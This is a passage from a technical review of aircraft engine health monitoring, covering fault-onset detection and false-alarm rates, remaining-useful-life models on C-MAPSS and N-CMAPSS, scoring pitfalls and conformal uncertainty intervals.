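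So the defence holds only if missing a fault costs more than about 200 reviews. That might be true if each alert leads only to a desk review of the data. The case would be much weaker if each alert led to a borescope inspection, and *Pneuma* warns that excessive false alarms can make inspection and maintenance prohibitively expensive. A miss also costs less than the argument assumes, since gas-path wear that one detector overlooks can still show up in the exhaust temperature margin. Engineers who receive 200 false alerts for each real one may stop taking alerts seriously, which would undo the gain in safety.

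To reduce false alerts, the team proposes a persistence rule that requires five consecutive windows above the threshold, but leaves the best number to future work. If windows were independent, the rule would allow only one false alert every 23 million flights. But consecutive windows share nine of their ten flights, so one odd flight, such as one with a sensor glitch, stays in the data for ten windows. If it pushes all ten over the threshold, the five-window rule doesn't help, and the 68 flagged flights would be about seven separate alerts a day. The true number could lie anywhere between those extremes, and only a count of alerts on healthy engines would determine it.

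### Blind tests with a known fault

NASA had already run a test that fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. *Aircraft Engine Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Borguet and colleagues, 2013) describes ProDiMES, a public benchmark that simulates a fleet using a version of the C-MAPSS engine model. Its blind test has about 10,000 engines with 50 flights each. Some engines stay healthy, and others develop one of 18 faults in a module, an actuator or a sensor. NASA withheld the answers, and entrants submitted a diagnosis for every flight.

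The rules allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 flights. The first ten flights were not scored, so entrants could use them to learn each engine's baseline. Faults that appeared at full size were scored for ten flights and those that grew over several flights were scored for 15, so the test rewarded early detection.

| Detector | Healthy flights per false alarm | Faulty flights flagged | Average delay (flights) |
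|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Glenn (shared by two methods) | 1,087 | 44.7% | 4.86 |
| University of Liège | 1,082 | 50.9% | 4.02 |
| Wright State University | 1,069 | 51.9% | 4.24 |

At these rates the example fleet would have about two false alarms a day instead of 68. The detectors flagged only about half of the faulty flights, partly because every flight between the fault and the first alarm counts as a miss. The Wright State detector flagged the most faulty flights, and the Liège detector raised its alarms soonest.

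The false-alarm limit affects any comparison of detectors. *Aircraft Engine Gas-Path Monitoring and Diagnostics Framework* (2021) compares later ProDiMES methods and finds that a detector tuned to meet the limit detected fewer faults than methods developed without regard to it. The paper's own method met the limit after its developers raised the number of healthy engines in its training data to 1,200. Adding enough to eliminate false alarms worsened the other results.

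ProDiMES does not test detectors on slow degradation, because its faults are either sudden or reach full size within several flights. Participants also asked for it to include outliers, missing data and overhauls that restore performance, all of which an airline's data would contain.

Engineers can also create a known onset on a real engine by deliberately introducing a fault. Rinehart and Simon did this with a turbofan in *An Integrated Architecture for Aircraft Engine Performance Monitoring and Fault Diagnostics*. Their method, which compares readings with an engine model, detected and located the faults in steady running and raised no false alarms on fault-free data.

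### Detecting the onset in N-CMAPSS

*Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (Cohen, Huan and Ni, 2023) uses the onset labels in N-CMAPSS to train models that predict whether an engine is still healthy, which modules will eventually fail, and how many flights remain. The models do not receive the health label as an input.

The study used 6,825 flights from 90 engines. It trained the models on 4,089 of these flights and tested them on the other 2,736, which came from engines not used in training. It reduced each flight to 129 numbers, mostly simple statistics such as the average and quartiles of each signal. The main model was a small neural network with layers of 64 and 32 units, and the study compared it with methods built from decision trees.

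Every method scored 0.99 on AUROC when distinguishing healthy flights from degraded ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded flight gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The methods scored 0.98 or 0.99 on AUPR, a similar measure based on precision and recall.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the inputs include the flight number, and in N-CMAPSS a high flight number nearly always means a degraded engine. On the three DS02 test engines listed earlier, flight number alone has an AUROC of about 0.98. Cohen and colleagues did not use DS02, but its onsets follow the same rule as those in the other subsets. Their inputs also include the flight class (short, medium or long), which helps predict the onset too.

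Henry and colleagues withheld engine age from their fuzzy tree. They argue that when every engine runs to failure, a model given the age can score well without detecting degradation.

AUROC also summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, while an airline has to choose one. If scores on healthy and degraded flights follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.99 means that a threshold with one false alarm per 1,000 healthy flights catches only 58% of degraded flights. Cohen and colleagues do not report how many flights after onset an alarm would come, or how many healthy engines would trigger a false alarm.

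Newer work on N-CMAPSS has concentrated on other questions. Henry and colleagues estimate component health and remaining life but do not use the health estimates to raise an alarm. Cheng and Miao benchmarked remaining-life estimates and found that the results depend on the RUL cap.

A test can be incomplete even when the onset of the fault is known. Dahiya and Gupta's sensor-fault method flagged only 36.9% of faulty turbofan readings. It picked the right sensor in 89.4% of those, so it both detected and located the fault in about a third of all faulty readings. They scored this experiment with their own procedure instead of the benchmark's official false-alarm protocol.

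### What a proper test would report

Engineers have had guidance on measurement for some time, including SAE International's *Diagnostic and Prognostic Metrics for Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems* (2020). A few figures would provide most of the information needed to evaluate onset detection.

The full distribution of detection delay is more informative than the average, which can hide an engine that gets little warning. Suppose ten engines each fail 50 flights after onset. One detector raises its alarm 12 flights after onset on every engine. Another takes 8 flights on nine engines and 48 on the tenth. Both have an average delay of 12 flights, but the second gives only two flights' warning on the tenth engine. Engines with a false alarm before onset need separate treatment, because otherwise a detector that is always in alarm would have a delay of zero.

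Engines that reach their limit without an alarm also need a separate count. They have no detection delay, so the average delay omits them and makes the detector look faster than it is. The count could reasonably include engines whose alarm came too late for the airline to arrange a spare.

Evaluators should count false alarms as separate alerts per healthy engine-flight and state the number of healthy flights. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent healthy flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one per 1,000 flights therefore takes about 3,000 healthy flights with no false alarms.

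N-CMAPSS has too few healthy flights to confirm a low false-alarm rate. About 40% of flights on the three DS02 test engines are healthy. If the same share held for the 2,736 test flights that Cohen and colleagues used, about 1,100 would be healthy. A detector with no false alarms on those flights could still raise five a day in the example fleet. Every engine in the dataset also develops a fault, as Henry and colleagues point out, so the dataset cannot be used to test a detector over a whole life of normal wear. Researchers would need to simulate additional engines without faults, as ProDiMES does.

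Finally, the test engines must be different from the training engines. If researchers split the data at random by window, a test window can share nine of its ten flights with a training window, so the model is tested largely on data it was trained on. Sánchez and colleagues chose their validation windows at random in this way and used them to decide when to stop training. By their description, they also took training data from the first 85% of each engine's life and evaluated on the last 15% of the same engines' lives, so the detector had already learned each engine's normal behaviour.

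The drone study *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* avoided the overlap by holding out a whole flight at a time. Henry and colleagues held out whole fault types in their remaining-life tests, and so discovered the large errors on fan faults. The same split would show whether a detector can detect a fault type absent from its training data. Scoring a simple flight counter on the same engines would show how much of the result comes from the sensors.

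## Estimating the flights that remain

After an alarm, an airline needs to know how many flights the engine has left. Most learned models take readings from a window of recent flights, often about 30, and output a single number, the remaining useful life. Developers train them on run-to-failure records, pairing each window with the number of flights the engine went on to make. Those records also include healthy flights, for which developers have to choose a target output.

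### The cap on remaining life

Suppose one engine fails after 150 flights and another after 300. At flight 20 the first has 130 flights left and the second has 280, but their readings may look the same because neither engine shows much damage. A model trained on both numbers would have to learn a difference that the sensors don't show. Developers avoid this by capping the target:

target = min(true RUL, cap)

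Capping the target goes back to a 2008 paper by Heimes on recurrent networks, which Cheng and Miao cite. The cap is usually 125 or 130 flights. Engines in FD001 last 206 flights on average. With a cap of 125, an engine with that lifespan has a target of 125 for its first 81 flights, and the target then falls by one per flight.

A cap therefore also implicitly assumes a change point for each engine. The training engines in FD001 lasted between 128 and 362 flights, so a cap of 125 puts the change point at flight 3 for the shortest-lived engine and flight 237 for the longest-lived, and nothing in the data supports either.

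The assumption affects much of the training data. In *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026) report that the target equals a cap of 125 for 39% of the training readings in FD001 and FD002 and 49% in FD003 and FD004. These readings all have the same correct answer, so a model gets them right just by recognising a healthy engine.

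### Deriving a cap from the damage curve

N-CMAPSS makes it possible to choose a cap less arbitrarily, because its makers published the formula for damage after onset. Cheng and Miao use it in CruiseBench, their July 2026 benchmark. They assume that a model cannot detect damage until it reaches 5% of its final value, and set the cap at the number of flights left at that point. Let L be the number of flights from onset to failure. The share of the final damage after τ flights is

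D(τ) = [exp(a·τᵇ) − 1] / [exp(a·Lᵇ) − 1]

They take a = 0.002 and b = 1.5, the middle of the simulator's ranges. For an engine that fails 40 flights after onset:

1. The exponent at failure is 0.002 × 40^1.5 = 0.506, so the final damage is exp(0.506) − 1 = 0.659, before any scaling.
2. Five per cent of that is 0.033.
3. Damage reaches 0.033 when τ^1.5 = 16.2, which is at τ = 6.4 flights.
4. That leaves 40 − 6.4 = 33.6 flights, so the cap is 34.

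A threshold of 10% would give a cap of 30, and a threshold of zero would give 40. With the threshold kept at 5%, the lowest and highest values of a and b that the simulator allows give caps of 35 and 31. The threshold therefore matters about as much as the shape of the damage curve. Cheng and Miao describe the threshold as a benchmark setting, not a measured limit of detection.

They also apply one cap to a whole subset, based on the engine that fails soonest after onset. In DS02 the cap is 34 flights, but training engine 5 ran for 72 flights after onset. Its target therefore stays at 34 for the first 38 flights of abnormal degradation. By then, on the same curve, the engine has a quarter of its final damage. A model trained this way cannot give an airline more than 34 flights' notice, however early it detects the fault.

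Lower caps also make models look more accurate. The best network in CruiseBench had an average RMSE of 4.56 flights with the zero threshold, 3.46 with 5% and 2.98 with 10%. The error fell by a third although the network design and the sensor data stayed the same.

### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks suit this task because they can follow a trend from flight to flight. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a paper on combat aircraft engines, reports an LSTM with an RMSE of 13.28 on FD001 and 15.71 on FD004. For FD004, the readings were first clustered by flight condition, and each cluster was scaled separately. The plain LSTM in Arunan and colleagues' comparison had an RMSE of 28.17 on FD004, so this scaling may explain much of the difference.

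Recurrent networks can also fail without an obvious sign. In CruiseBench, an LSTM and a GRU, a simpler relative, had RMSEs of 13.97 and 13.90 on DS04, the subset with fan faults. These engines average 86 flights and the target is capped at 43, so always guessing the average target would give an RMSE of about 14. The networks had apparently learned almost nothing about fan damage, which Henry and colleagues also found hard to detect in the sensor data.

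### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small learned filters along the window. Each filter responds to a short pattern, such as a temperature rise over three flights, and later layers combine these patterns into longer ones. In *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same data. Their convolutional network had RMSEs of 14.99 on FD001 and 14.66 on FD003, compared with 12.93 and 11.19 for their LSTM.

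A network's training target can matter more than its layers. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, trained a convolutional network with temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning. An engine's remaining life at one flight equals one plus its remaining life at the next, so the training target for a flight is a count of the next few flights plus the network's own estimate of the life remaining after them. The network can therefore learn from a record that stops before failure.

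Yan and colleagues tested this by cutting the C-MAPSS records into short anonymous fragments, most of which ended before failure. With 10% of the fragments, the average error was 23 to 26% of an engine's life, depending on the subset. The same network trained in the usual way, which can use only the fragments that end in failure, had errors of 41 to 65%. This is promising for airlines, whose records also mostly end before failure. However, the fragments were chosen at random. Airlines often remove engines because they are worn, and Yan and colleagues note that their test does not cover that kind of selection.

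### Attention models

An attention model, or transformer, compares all the flights in a window with one another and learns how much weight to give each. It can relate distant flights directly, without passing information through the flights between them. But it tends to need a lot of training data, and C-MAPSS has only 100 to 260 training engines per subset.

*MsFormer* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with simple averaging in the first two of its four stages. It also samples the 28-flight window at several spacings, starting with every fourth flight, because adjacent flights are nearly identical. Its RMSEs of 13.64 on FD002 and 14.81 on FD004 were the lowest in the paper's comparison, where an older convolutional network had 14.69 and 15.40.

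*Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) adapts C-MAPSS to deciding when to recalibrate instruments. A transformer was the most accurate model on FD001 and FD003, but a method built from decision trees did better on FD004.

### Ensembles and language models

An ensemble combines several models so that their errors may partly cancel. Hossain and colleagues trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and two hybrids, then trained a set of decision trees to combine the four estimates into one. They trained the trees on estimates for windows held out of each network's training, so that the errors in those estimates would be realistic. The ensemble had RMSEs of 9.99 on FD001 and 8.61 on FD003.

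The description suggests that Hossain and colleagues split those windows at random instead of by engine. If so, the overlap between neighbouring windows would make each network's errors smaller in the trees' training data than on a new engine. In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of bearings, changing only how the windows were split moved the reported accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

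*Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Dimidov and Frank, 2026) tests three general-purpose language models that can read images. For each FD001 test engine, Dimidov and Frank found similar stretches in the training records, plotted them alongside the test engine's readings, and asked the model to estimate the remaining flights as a number from 0 to 125. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an RMSE of 22.69, compared with 14.54 for a 2021 network built for the task and 41.98 for always guessing the mean. It also explained its estimates in words, but Dimidov and Frank did not evaluate the explanations systematically.

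| Source | Model | FD001 | FD002 | FD003 | FD004 | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictive Maintenance* | LSTM | 13.28 | | | 15.71 | FD004 scaled by flight condition |
| Hossain and colleagues | LSTM | 12.93 | | 11.19 | | Cap 125, window of 40 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Convolutional | 14.99 | | 14.66 | | Cap 125, window of 40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Attention | | 13.64 | | 14.81 | Window of 28 |
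| Hossain and colleagues | Ensemble | 9.99 | | 8.61 | | Cap 125, window of 40 |
| Dimidov and Frank | Language model | 22.69 | | | | Cap 125, window of 30 |

Hakyemez and Gökhan provide the most useful comparison of model families. They ran five kinds of model through the same procedure with a cap of 125, and chose each model's settings on engines held out from the training data. Average R², the share of the variation in true remaining life that the estimates explain, was about 0.89 for each of the three tuning objectives they used. The ranking of the models changed from one setup to another, and simpler models often beat deeper ones. On records of real hard disks, the best R² was only about 0.34.

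### The asymmetric score

RMSE treats an estimate that is 20 flights too long the same as one that is 20 too short, although only the first could keep a worn engine flying. The score from the 2008 contest penalises overestimates more. As *FedCMAPSS* (2026) defines it, an estimate whose error is d (estimated minus true remaining life) contributes

exp(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0, and exp(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0

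and the total is usually the sum over all test engines. Lower is better.

| Size of error (flights) | Cost if too long | Cost if too short |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 147 | 46 |
| 70 | 1,096 | 217 |

Because the penalty grows exponentially, one engine can dominate the total score. If a model overestimates by 10 flights on each of 100 engines, its RMSE is 10 and its score is 172. If it overestimates by 50 on one of them instead, the RMSE rises to 11.1 but the score rises to 318. In Dimidov and Frank's results, the smallest language model had an RMSE of 43.12, barely worse than always guessing the mean, but its average score was 127,441, compared with 20,302 for guessing the mean.

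The penalty for overestimates is mild given its purpose. If a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 flights, shifting every estimate down by only about four flights gives the best score. The score also does not depend on how much life the engine has left, so overestimating by 20 flights gets the same penalty with 100 flights left as with 10. Hakyemez and Gökhan therefore also report the share of estimates within 20% of the true value, which allows an error of 20 flights when 100 remain and two when 10 remain.

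Training a model directly on the score does not guarantee a good score. Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model*, trained one this way on FD001 and reports an RMSE of 17.52 and a score of 922. Seven older models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, including an LSTM, have better FD001 scores, between 206 and 362. Abdullah writes that most estimates were too low, as intended, but the estimates averaged 1.1 flights too high, so a few large overestimates must have outweighed the low ones. The paper's discussion also gives different results for the same model, an RMSE of 19.34 and a score of 1,167.

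Total scores are comparable only when they sum the same number of estimates. MsFormer scores 767 on FD002 and 961 on FD004, or about 3.0 and 3.9 per engine. Henry and colleagues report an average per estimate, which is 2.41 in cross-validation on all fault types in N-CMAPSS. The best network in CruiseBench scores about 25,000 per subset, and the total is so high mostly because it covers tens of thousands of windows.

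### Why leaderboards mislead

Papers usually rank a new model against figures copied from earlier papers, but those figures are often not comparable. One difference is the standard deviation of the true values, which equals RMSE/√(1 − R²). It is 31 flights for Hossain and colleagues, whose ensemble appears to beat every other FD001 result in the table above by about three flights. It is 42 flights for Abdullah and for Dimidov and Frank, who also tested on FD001.

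Capping the true values at 125 narrows their spread, but probably not by that much, so the ensemble may have been tested on easier targets. With the same R² and a spread of 42 flights, its RMSE would be about 13, which is ordinary for FD001.

Chance also affects these scores. FD001 has 100 test engines, and if errors follow a bell curve, an RMSE of 13.3 has a standard error of about 0.9. On FD004, with 248 test engines, the standard error is about 0.7 for MsFormer, more than its lead of 0.6 over the older convolutional network. Models tend to make large errors on the same engines, which reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, but papers rarely calculate that uncertainty. The spreads they do report usually come from training the same model several times. Henry and colleagues point out that theirs describe the training procedure, not the uncertainty from having few engines.

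Settings vary even more on N-CMAPSS. Of the 15 earlier studies that Cheng and Miao list, eight used only DS02, which has three test engines. Eleven did not report a RUL cap, and others used a cap of 65, 120 or none. Some studies kept every reading, while another kept only 1 in 1,000. One study gave its model the simulator's hidden health parameters as inputs, which an airline would not have.

Sampling alone can change the results a great deal. When Cheng and Miao trained their best network on about a third as many windows, its RMSE on the fan subset rose from 4.72 to 8.02, though its average RMSE rose only from 3.46 to 3.69.

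Another problem is that some studies choose their results by test error. In CruiseBench, each network trained for 50 passes through the data, and Cheng and Miao recorded the lowest test RMSE from each run. An airline could not do this, because it would not know which version was best until the engines had failed. Yan and colleagues also chose their settings by test RMSE, and acknowledge that their results "may be optimistic". They explain that they followed C-MAPSS practice because no separate data existed for that choice. But Hakyemez and Gökhan made such data by holding out about 15% of the training engines.

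This bias grows with the number of versions a team tries. If ten equally good versions have test errors that vary independently with a standard deviation of half a flight, the best one will look about 0.8 flights better than the average. That is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

Ramasso and Saxena concluded in their 2014 review that "not all comparisons of performance can be considered valid". Only 11 of the 40 publications they analysed used the full training and test sets as intended. Some tested on parts of the training records, some compared results across different subsets, and the measures of error varied from paper to paper.

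### Cruise only or the whole flight

CruiseBench shows how one such choice, which part of each flight to use, can change which model appears best. The N-CMAPSS records include climb and descent, when altitude and throttle change constantly. Cheng and Miao keep only cruise, which they define as the longest level stretch at high altitude, lasting at least 513 seconds. This leaves 27% of the readings and drops the 420 of 7,473 flights that have no such stretch.

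Four networks were trained on windows of 256 consecutive seconds. The two best were a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters skip readings to cover a longer stretch of time, and TSMixer, which alternately combines readings over time and across sensors.

| Data | TSMixer RMSE | TCN RMSE | Training windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise only | 3.46 | 3.89 | 1.1 million |
| Whole flight | 3.00 | 2.95 | 4.3 million |

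TSMixer is ahead of TCN on cruise data, but the two are effectively tied on whole flights. TCN leads there by only 0.05 flights, while TSMixer's results typically varied by 0.77 between repeated trainings.

The reason is uncertain. Cheng and Miao attribute the change to TCN gaining more from the mix of flight stages. But the whole-flight data also had four times as many training windows, and they did not test the two effects separately.

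Even the cruise ranking is an average over nine subsets, and the order changes between them. TCN did better than TSMixer on DS08a, and the GRU that failed on fan faults did best on DS02. An airline choosing a model would need results for its own engine type and flight pattern.

### Measuring maintenance cost

An airline cares about an estimate's error only insofar as it leads to a worse decision. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, measure this directly. They pair a model with a rule for acting on its estimates, apply both to complete run-to-failure records, and calculate the long-run cost per flight:

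R = average maintenance cost per engine life / average length of an engine life

They then compare R with its value under perfect foresight, in which the airline replaces each engine at the last opportunity before failure:

M = (R − R_perfect) / R_perfect

An M of 0 means that better estimates could not save any money, and an M of 5% means that imperfect estimates raise costs by 5%.

The team tested this on FD001, training on 80 run-to-failure records and evaluating on the other 20. The airline had a chance to replace an engine every 10 flights, and a planned replacement cost a tenth as much as a failure. Under the simpler rule, the airline replaced an engine when the model gave at least a 10% chance of failure within the next 10 flights. With an LSTM, no engine failed under this rule and M was 1.62%. A more elaborate rule, which used the full range of possible remaining lives, gave an M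 of 4.76%, also with an LSTM.

The decisions behind the two results were similar, although the results look very different. The elaborate rule replaced 13 of the 20 engines one step earlier, losing 130 of about 4,300 flights. A single failure among the 20 engines would have mattered far more, because M would then have been about 45%, the same as if the airline had replaced every engine 68 flights too early.

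Setting the rule's threshold is therefore risky when failures are expensive. Kamariotis and colleagues tuned it on the 80 training engines, assuming a failure costs 100 times as much as a planned replacement. No engines failed at a threshold of 85%, but two failed at 90%, which would more than triple the cost per flight. The best threshold was so high because the model's probabilities were too high, so the rule depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are.

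A second test included ordering the replacement part, which took 20 flights to arrive. For an engine that failed at flight 200, the rule ordered the part at flight 170 and called for replacement at flight 180, 10 flights before the part was due. RMSE would not capture this mistake, because it comes from the timing of the two decisions relative to each other.

The metric can compare models that output a number of flights with models that output only a probability. It is also less sensitive to the RUL cap, since the decisions depend on estimates made close to failure, well below any usual cap. But M depends on the assumed costs. The metric also treats the engine as a single part that is as good as new once replaced, whereas a real shop visit restores only some of the lost margin and has to fit around shop slots and other repairs. Kamariotis and colleagues caution that estimates of M from 20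 engines are very uncertain.

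## Stating how uncertain an estimate is and what it rests on

An airline with a repair-shop slot free in 30 flights needs to know whether an engine will last until then. The planner needs a lower bound on the engine's remaining life, which is a number of flights that the engine will outlast with a stated probability. A best guess isn't enough, because if a model overestimates remaining life as often as it underestimates it, about half of the engines estimated to have 60 flights left will reach their limit sooner.

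Suppose a model estimates that an engine has 60 flights left, and the model's errors follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 8 flights, the engine has a 95% chance of lasting at least 60 − 1.645 × 8 = 47 flights, so it can wait for the maintenance slot. If the standard deviation is 25 flights, that lower bound falls to 19 flights and the engine can't wait. For cabin-air compressors, *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* proposes removing a unit when the lower end of its interval reaches a safety threshold, regardless of the best estimate.

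### Scatter in the engines, ignorance in the model

Two engines with identical readings can fail after different numbers of flights because of sensor noise, manufacturing differences and how the airline flies them. Statisticians call this scatter aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example about a fault that was rare in its training data, and more data reduces it. Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, note that in practice it is hard to collect enough data to cover all the ways an engine can fail. An airline can plan around scatter with a wider margin, but high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to inspect the engine.

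To estimate scatter, developers train a network to output two numbers, an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. For a true remaining life y, training minimises the average of

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

A larger σ shrinks the first term but raises the second, so the best σ for a group of similar cases is the typical size of their errors. Basora and colleagues warn that networks trained this way tend to output a σ that is too small.

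Developers can estimate the uncertainty due to a model's limited knowledge by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose five networks predict 52, 55, 60, 63 and 70 remaining flights, each with a standard deviation of 8 flights for the scatter in outcomes. The average prediction is 60, the variance between the networks is 39.6, and the variance from scatter is 8² = 64. The combined standard deviation is √(64 + 39.6) ≈ 10.2 flights, which reduces the lower 95% bound from 47 flights to 43.

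Basora and colleagues compared such methods on N-CMAPSS and found that none was clearly best. Ensembles and dropout (randomly switching off units, as Thil and colleagues did) generally gave more cautious intervals than Bayesian networks, which learn a range of values for each weight.

Disagreement between models measures only the uncertainty that more data could reduce. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) built intervals from the disagreement among 100 models and notes that they leave out the scatter that no amount of data would remove.

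### An interval learned from C-MAPSS

Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a network on the four C-MAPSS subsets to output both an estimate and its scatter. Its 95% intervals contained the true remaining life for 93.5 to 95.2% of test engines across the subsets. The other intervals tested, at 90% and 99%, missed their target coverage by up to seven percentage points. Basora and colleagues had already described several studies that modelled scatter, though Sharma presents learning it as new to C-MAPSS.

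The network's average σ was 8.4 flights on FD001 and 10.7 on FD004. The FD001 figure is hard to reconcile with the reported errors. If the errors followed the bell curves that the network outputs, a σ of 8.4 would mean an average error of about 6.7 flights, but Sharma reports 12.0 for the best run. Intervals based on so small a σ would be unlikely to cover 95% of engines, so the figures may come from different runs.

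Sharma also tested a rule on FD001 that triggers maintenance when the estimate is 30 flights or fewer. It caught 24 of the 25 engines that were due and flagged three others too early. Of the 100 estimates, 35 were too long, the worst by 50.3 flights. Sharma argues that the intervals provide extra margin for such cases, but the rule uses only the best guess. Applying it to the lower end of each interval would have shown whether the margin catches the missed engine and how many more engines would be removed too early.

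The network also learns only the scatter in its training data, so it could output a small σ with a badly wrong estimate for a fault that is absent from that data.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any model's estimates by measuring the model's errors on engines that it was not trained on. In its simplest form, developers do the following:

1. They set aside some run-to-failure engines, called calibration engines, and train the model on the rest.
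2. They pick one flight at random from each calibration engine, estimate the remaining life there, and record the size of the error.
3. They sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where 1 − α is the desired coverage and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. They add that error to each new estimate and subtract it, which gives the two ends of the interval.

With 99 calibration engines and 90% coverage, the interval's half-width is the 90th smallest absolute error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 22 flights, an estimate of 60 flights becomes an interval from 38 to 82.

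If nothing sets the new engine apart from the 99 calibration engines, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model will have larger errors and so wider intervals.

To get a lower bound, developers can rank the signed errors (estimate minus truth) and subtract the error at the chosen rank from the new estimate. If the 90th smallest signed error is 17 flights, an estimate of 60 flights gives a lower bound of 43.

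In work dating from 2022, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier applied conformal prediction to engine prognostics (*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, 2023). They used it with a convolutional network and a set of decision trees on C-MAPSS, held back 10% of the training engines for calibration, and repeated the experiment with 15 random splits.

The simplest form gives every engine an interval of the same width, so they also tried versions in which the width varies. One divides each error by a prediction of how large it should be. Another, conformalised quantile regression, trains the model to output a low and a high percentile, then widens or narrows that band using the calibration errors. It gave the narrowest intervals on average. A version that gives more weight to calibration readings from a similar flight number had the best average coverage.

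### How far the guarantee reaches

Very high coverage needs many engines. With 99 calibration engines, 99.9% coverage requires the 100th-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite and the lower bound on remaining life is zero. At least 999 calibration engines are needed, and with exactly 999 the bound depends on the largest error alone, so one unusual engine would set it for the whole fleet. The four C-MAPSS subsets have only 709 training engines between them.

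The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. With a particular set of 99 engines, the true coverage of a 90% interval is typically within about three percentage points of the target. With ten engines, a 10% share of FD001, the typical deviation is about eight points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues more generally that the standard guarantee usually loses its relevance when there is little calibration data.

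The coverage guarantee also applies to only one estimate per engine. A monitor updates its estimate after every flight, so the chance that at least one bound is too high during an engine's life is greater than the chance for any single bound.

The most serious limit for maintenance is that coverage can be right on average but wrong for the cases that matter most. Boruah's conformal intervals for steel strength covered 91.8% of samples overall, but only 75.8% of the quarter with the highest predicted strength. Boruah also cites a proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every case without further assumptions about the data.

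Calibrating separately within groups is a partial remedy. When Boruah calibrated separately for four ranges of predicted strength, coverage was between 91.7 and 93.9% in every group, and the intervals were 12% wider on average. An airline could group engines by predicted remaining life, but splitting 99 engines into four groups leaves about 25 in each, too few to guarantee coverage above about 96%.

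In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured coverage separately for engines at different distances from failure. They trained on FD001 with a RUL cap of 125 and tested nominal 95% intervals on engines outside the training data. They also compared calibrating on whole engines with calibrating on individual flights drawn at random from all engines.

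| Method | Calibration data | Overall coverage | Coverage in worst band of remaining life | Interval width (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for all | Whole engines | 96% | 90% | about 83 |
| Same width for all | Random flights | 90% | 78% | about 63 |
| Quantile regression | Whole engines | 95% | 85% | about 68 |
| Quantile regression | Random flights | 93% | 81% | about 60 |

Calibrating on randomly chosen flights makes the intervals too narrow. The model has already trained on other flights of the same engines, so its calibration errors are smaller than its errors on a new engine. The same overlap between neighbouring flights also inflates detector scores.

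The widths of the intervals matter as much as their coverage. An interval 83 flights wide extends about 41 flights on either side of the estimate, so every estimate below 41 has a lower bound of zero. That bound is valid, but it does not help a planner choose a date within the last 40 flights.

### New routes and new engine types

The guarantee requires that the calibration engines and the new engine be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the joint probability of their data. An engine on a hotter or shorter route may violate that condition, and a new engine type almost certainly does. Calibration also needs engines whose true remaining life is known, but few engines in a well-maintained fleet reach their limit, and those few may not resemble the rest.

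Weighted conformal prediction can handle some changes of route by giving more weight to calibration engines that flew in conditions like the new engine's. Suppose 9 of 99 calibration engines flew similar routes and have a weight of 1, and the other 90 have a weight of 0.05, for a total of 13.5. The new engine adds a weight of 1, which is 6.9% of the new total of 14.5. Its error is unknown, so the method allows for it to be infinite. A finite interval can therefore guarantee at most 93.1% coverage. For 95% coverage, the method returns an infinite interval, which gives no useful bound.

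Weighting the readings works only if the recorded conditions explain the difference between the engines. A new fault can produce readings within the familiar range that correspond to a different remaining life, and weighting cannot correct for that. Lawal and colleagues tested this by training on the compressor faults of FD001 and testing on FD003, which adds fan faults. The same-width conformal intervals still covered 94% of cases. That is reassuring, but the test was not severe, because FD003 also includes compressor faults and the intervals were already wide. The weighted method gave no answer in 37% of cases and covered 97% of the rest, though that coverage was not guaranteed.

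Coverage fell far below target when the new conditions lay wholly outside the training range. Lawal and colleagues tested this on five other engineering datasets, for example by predicting a power plant's output on days hotter than any in its training records. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, the interval contained the true value in 46% of cases on average, against a target of 95%. Tuning the models on the old data did not help.

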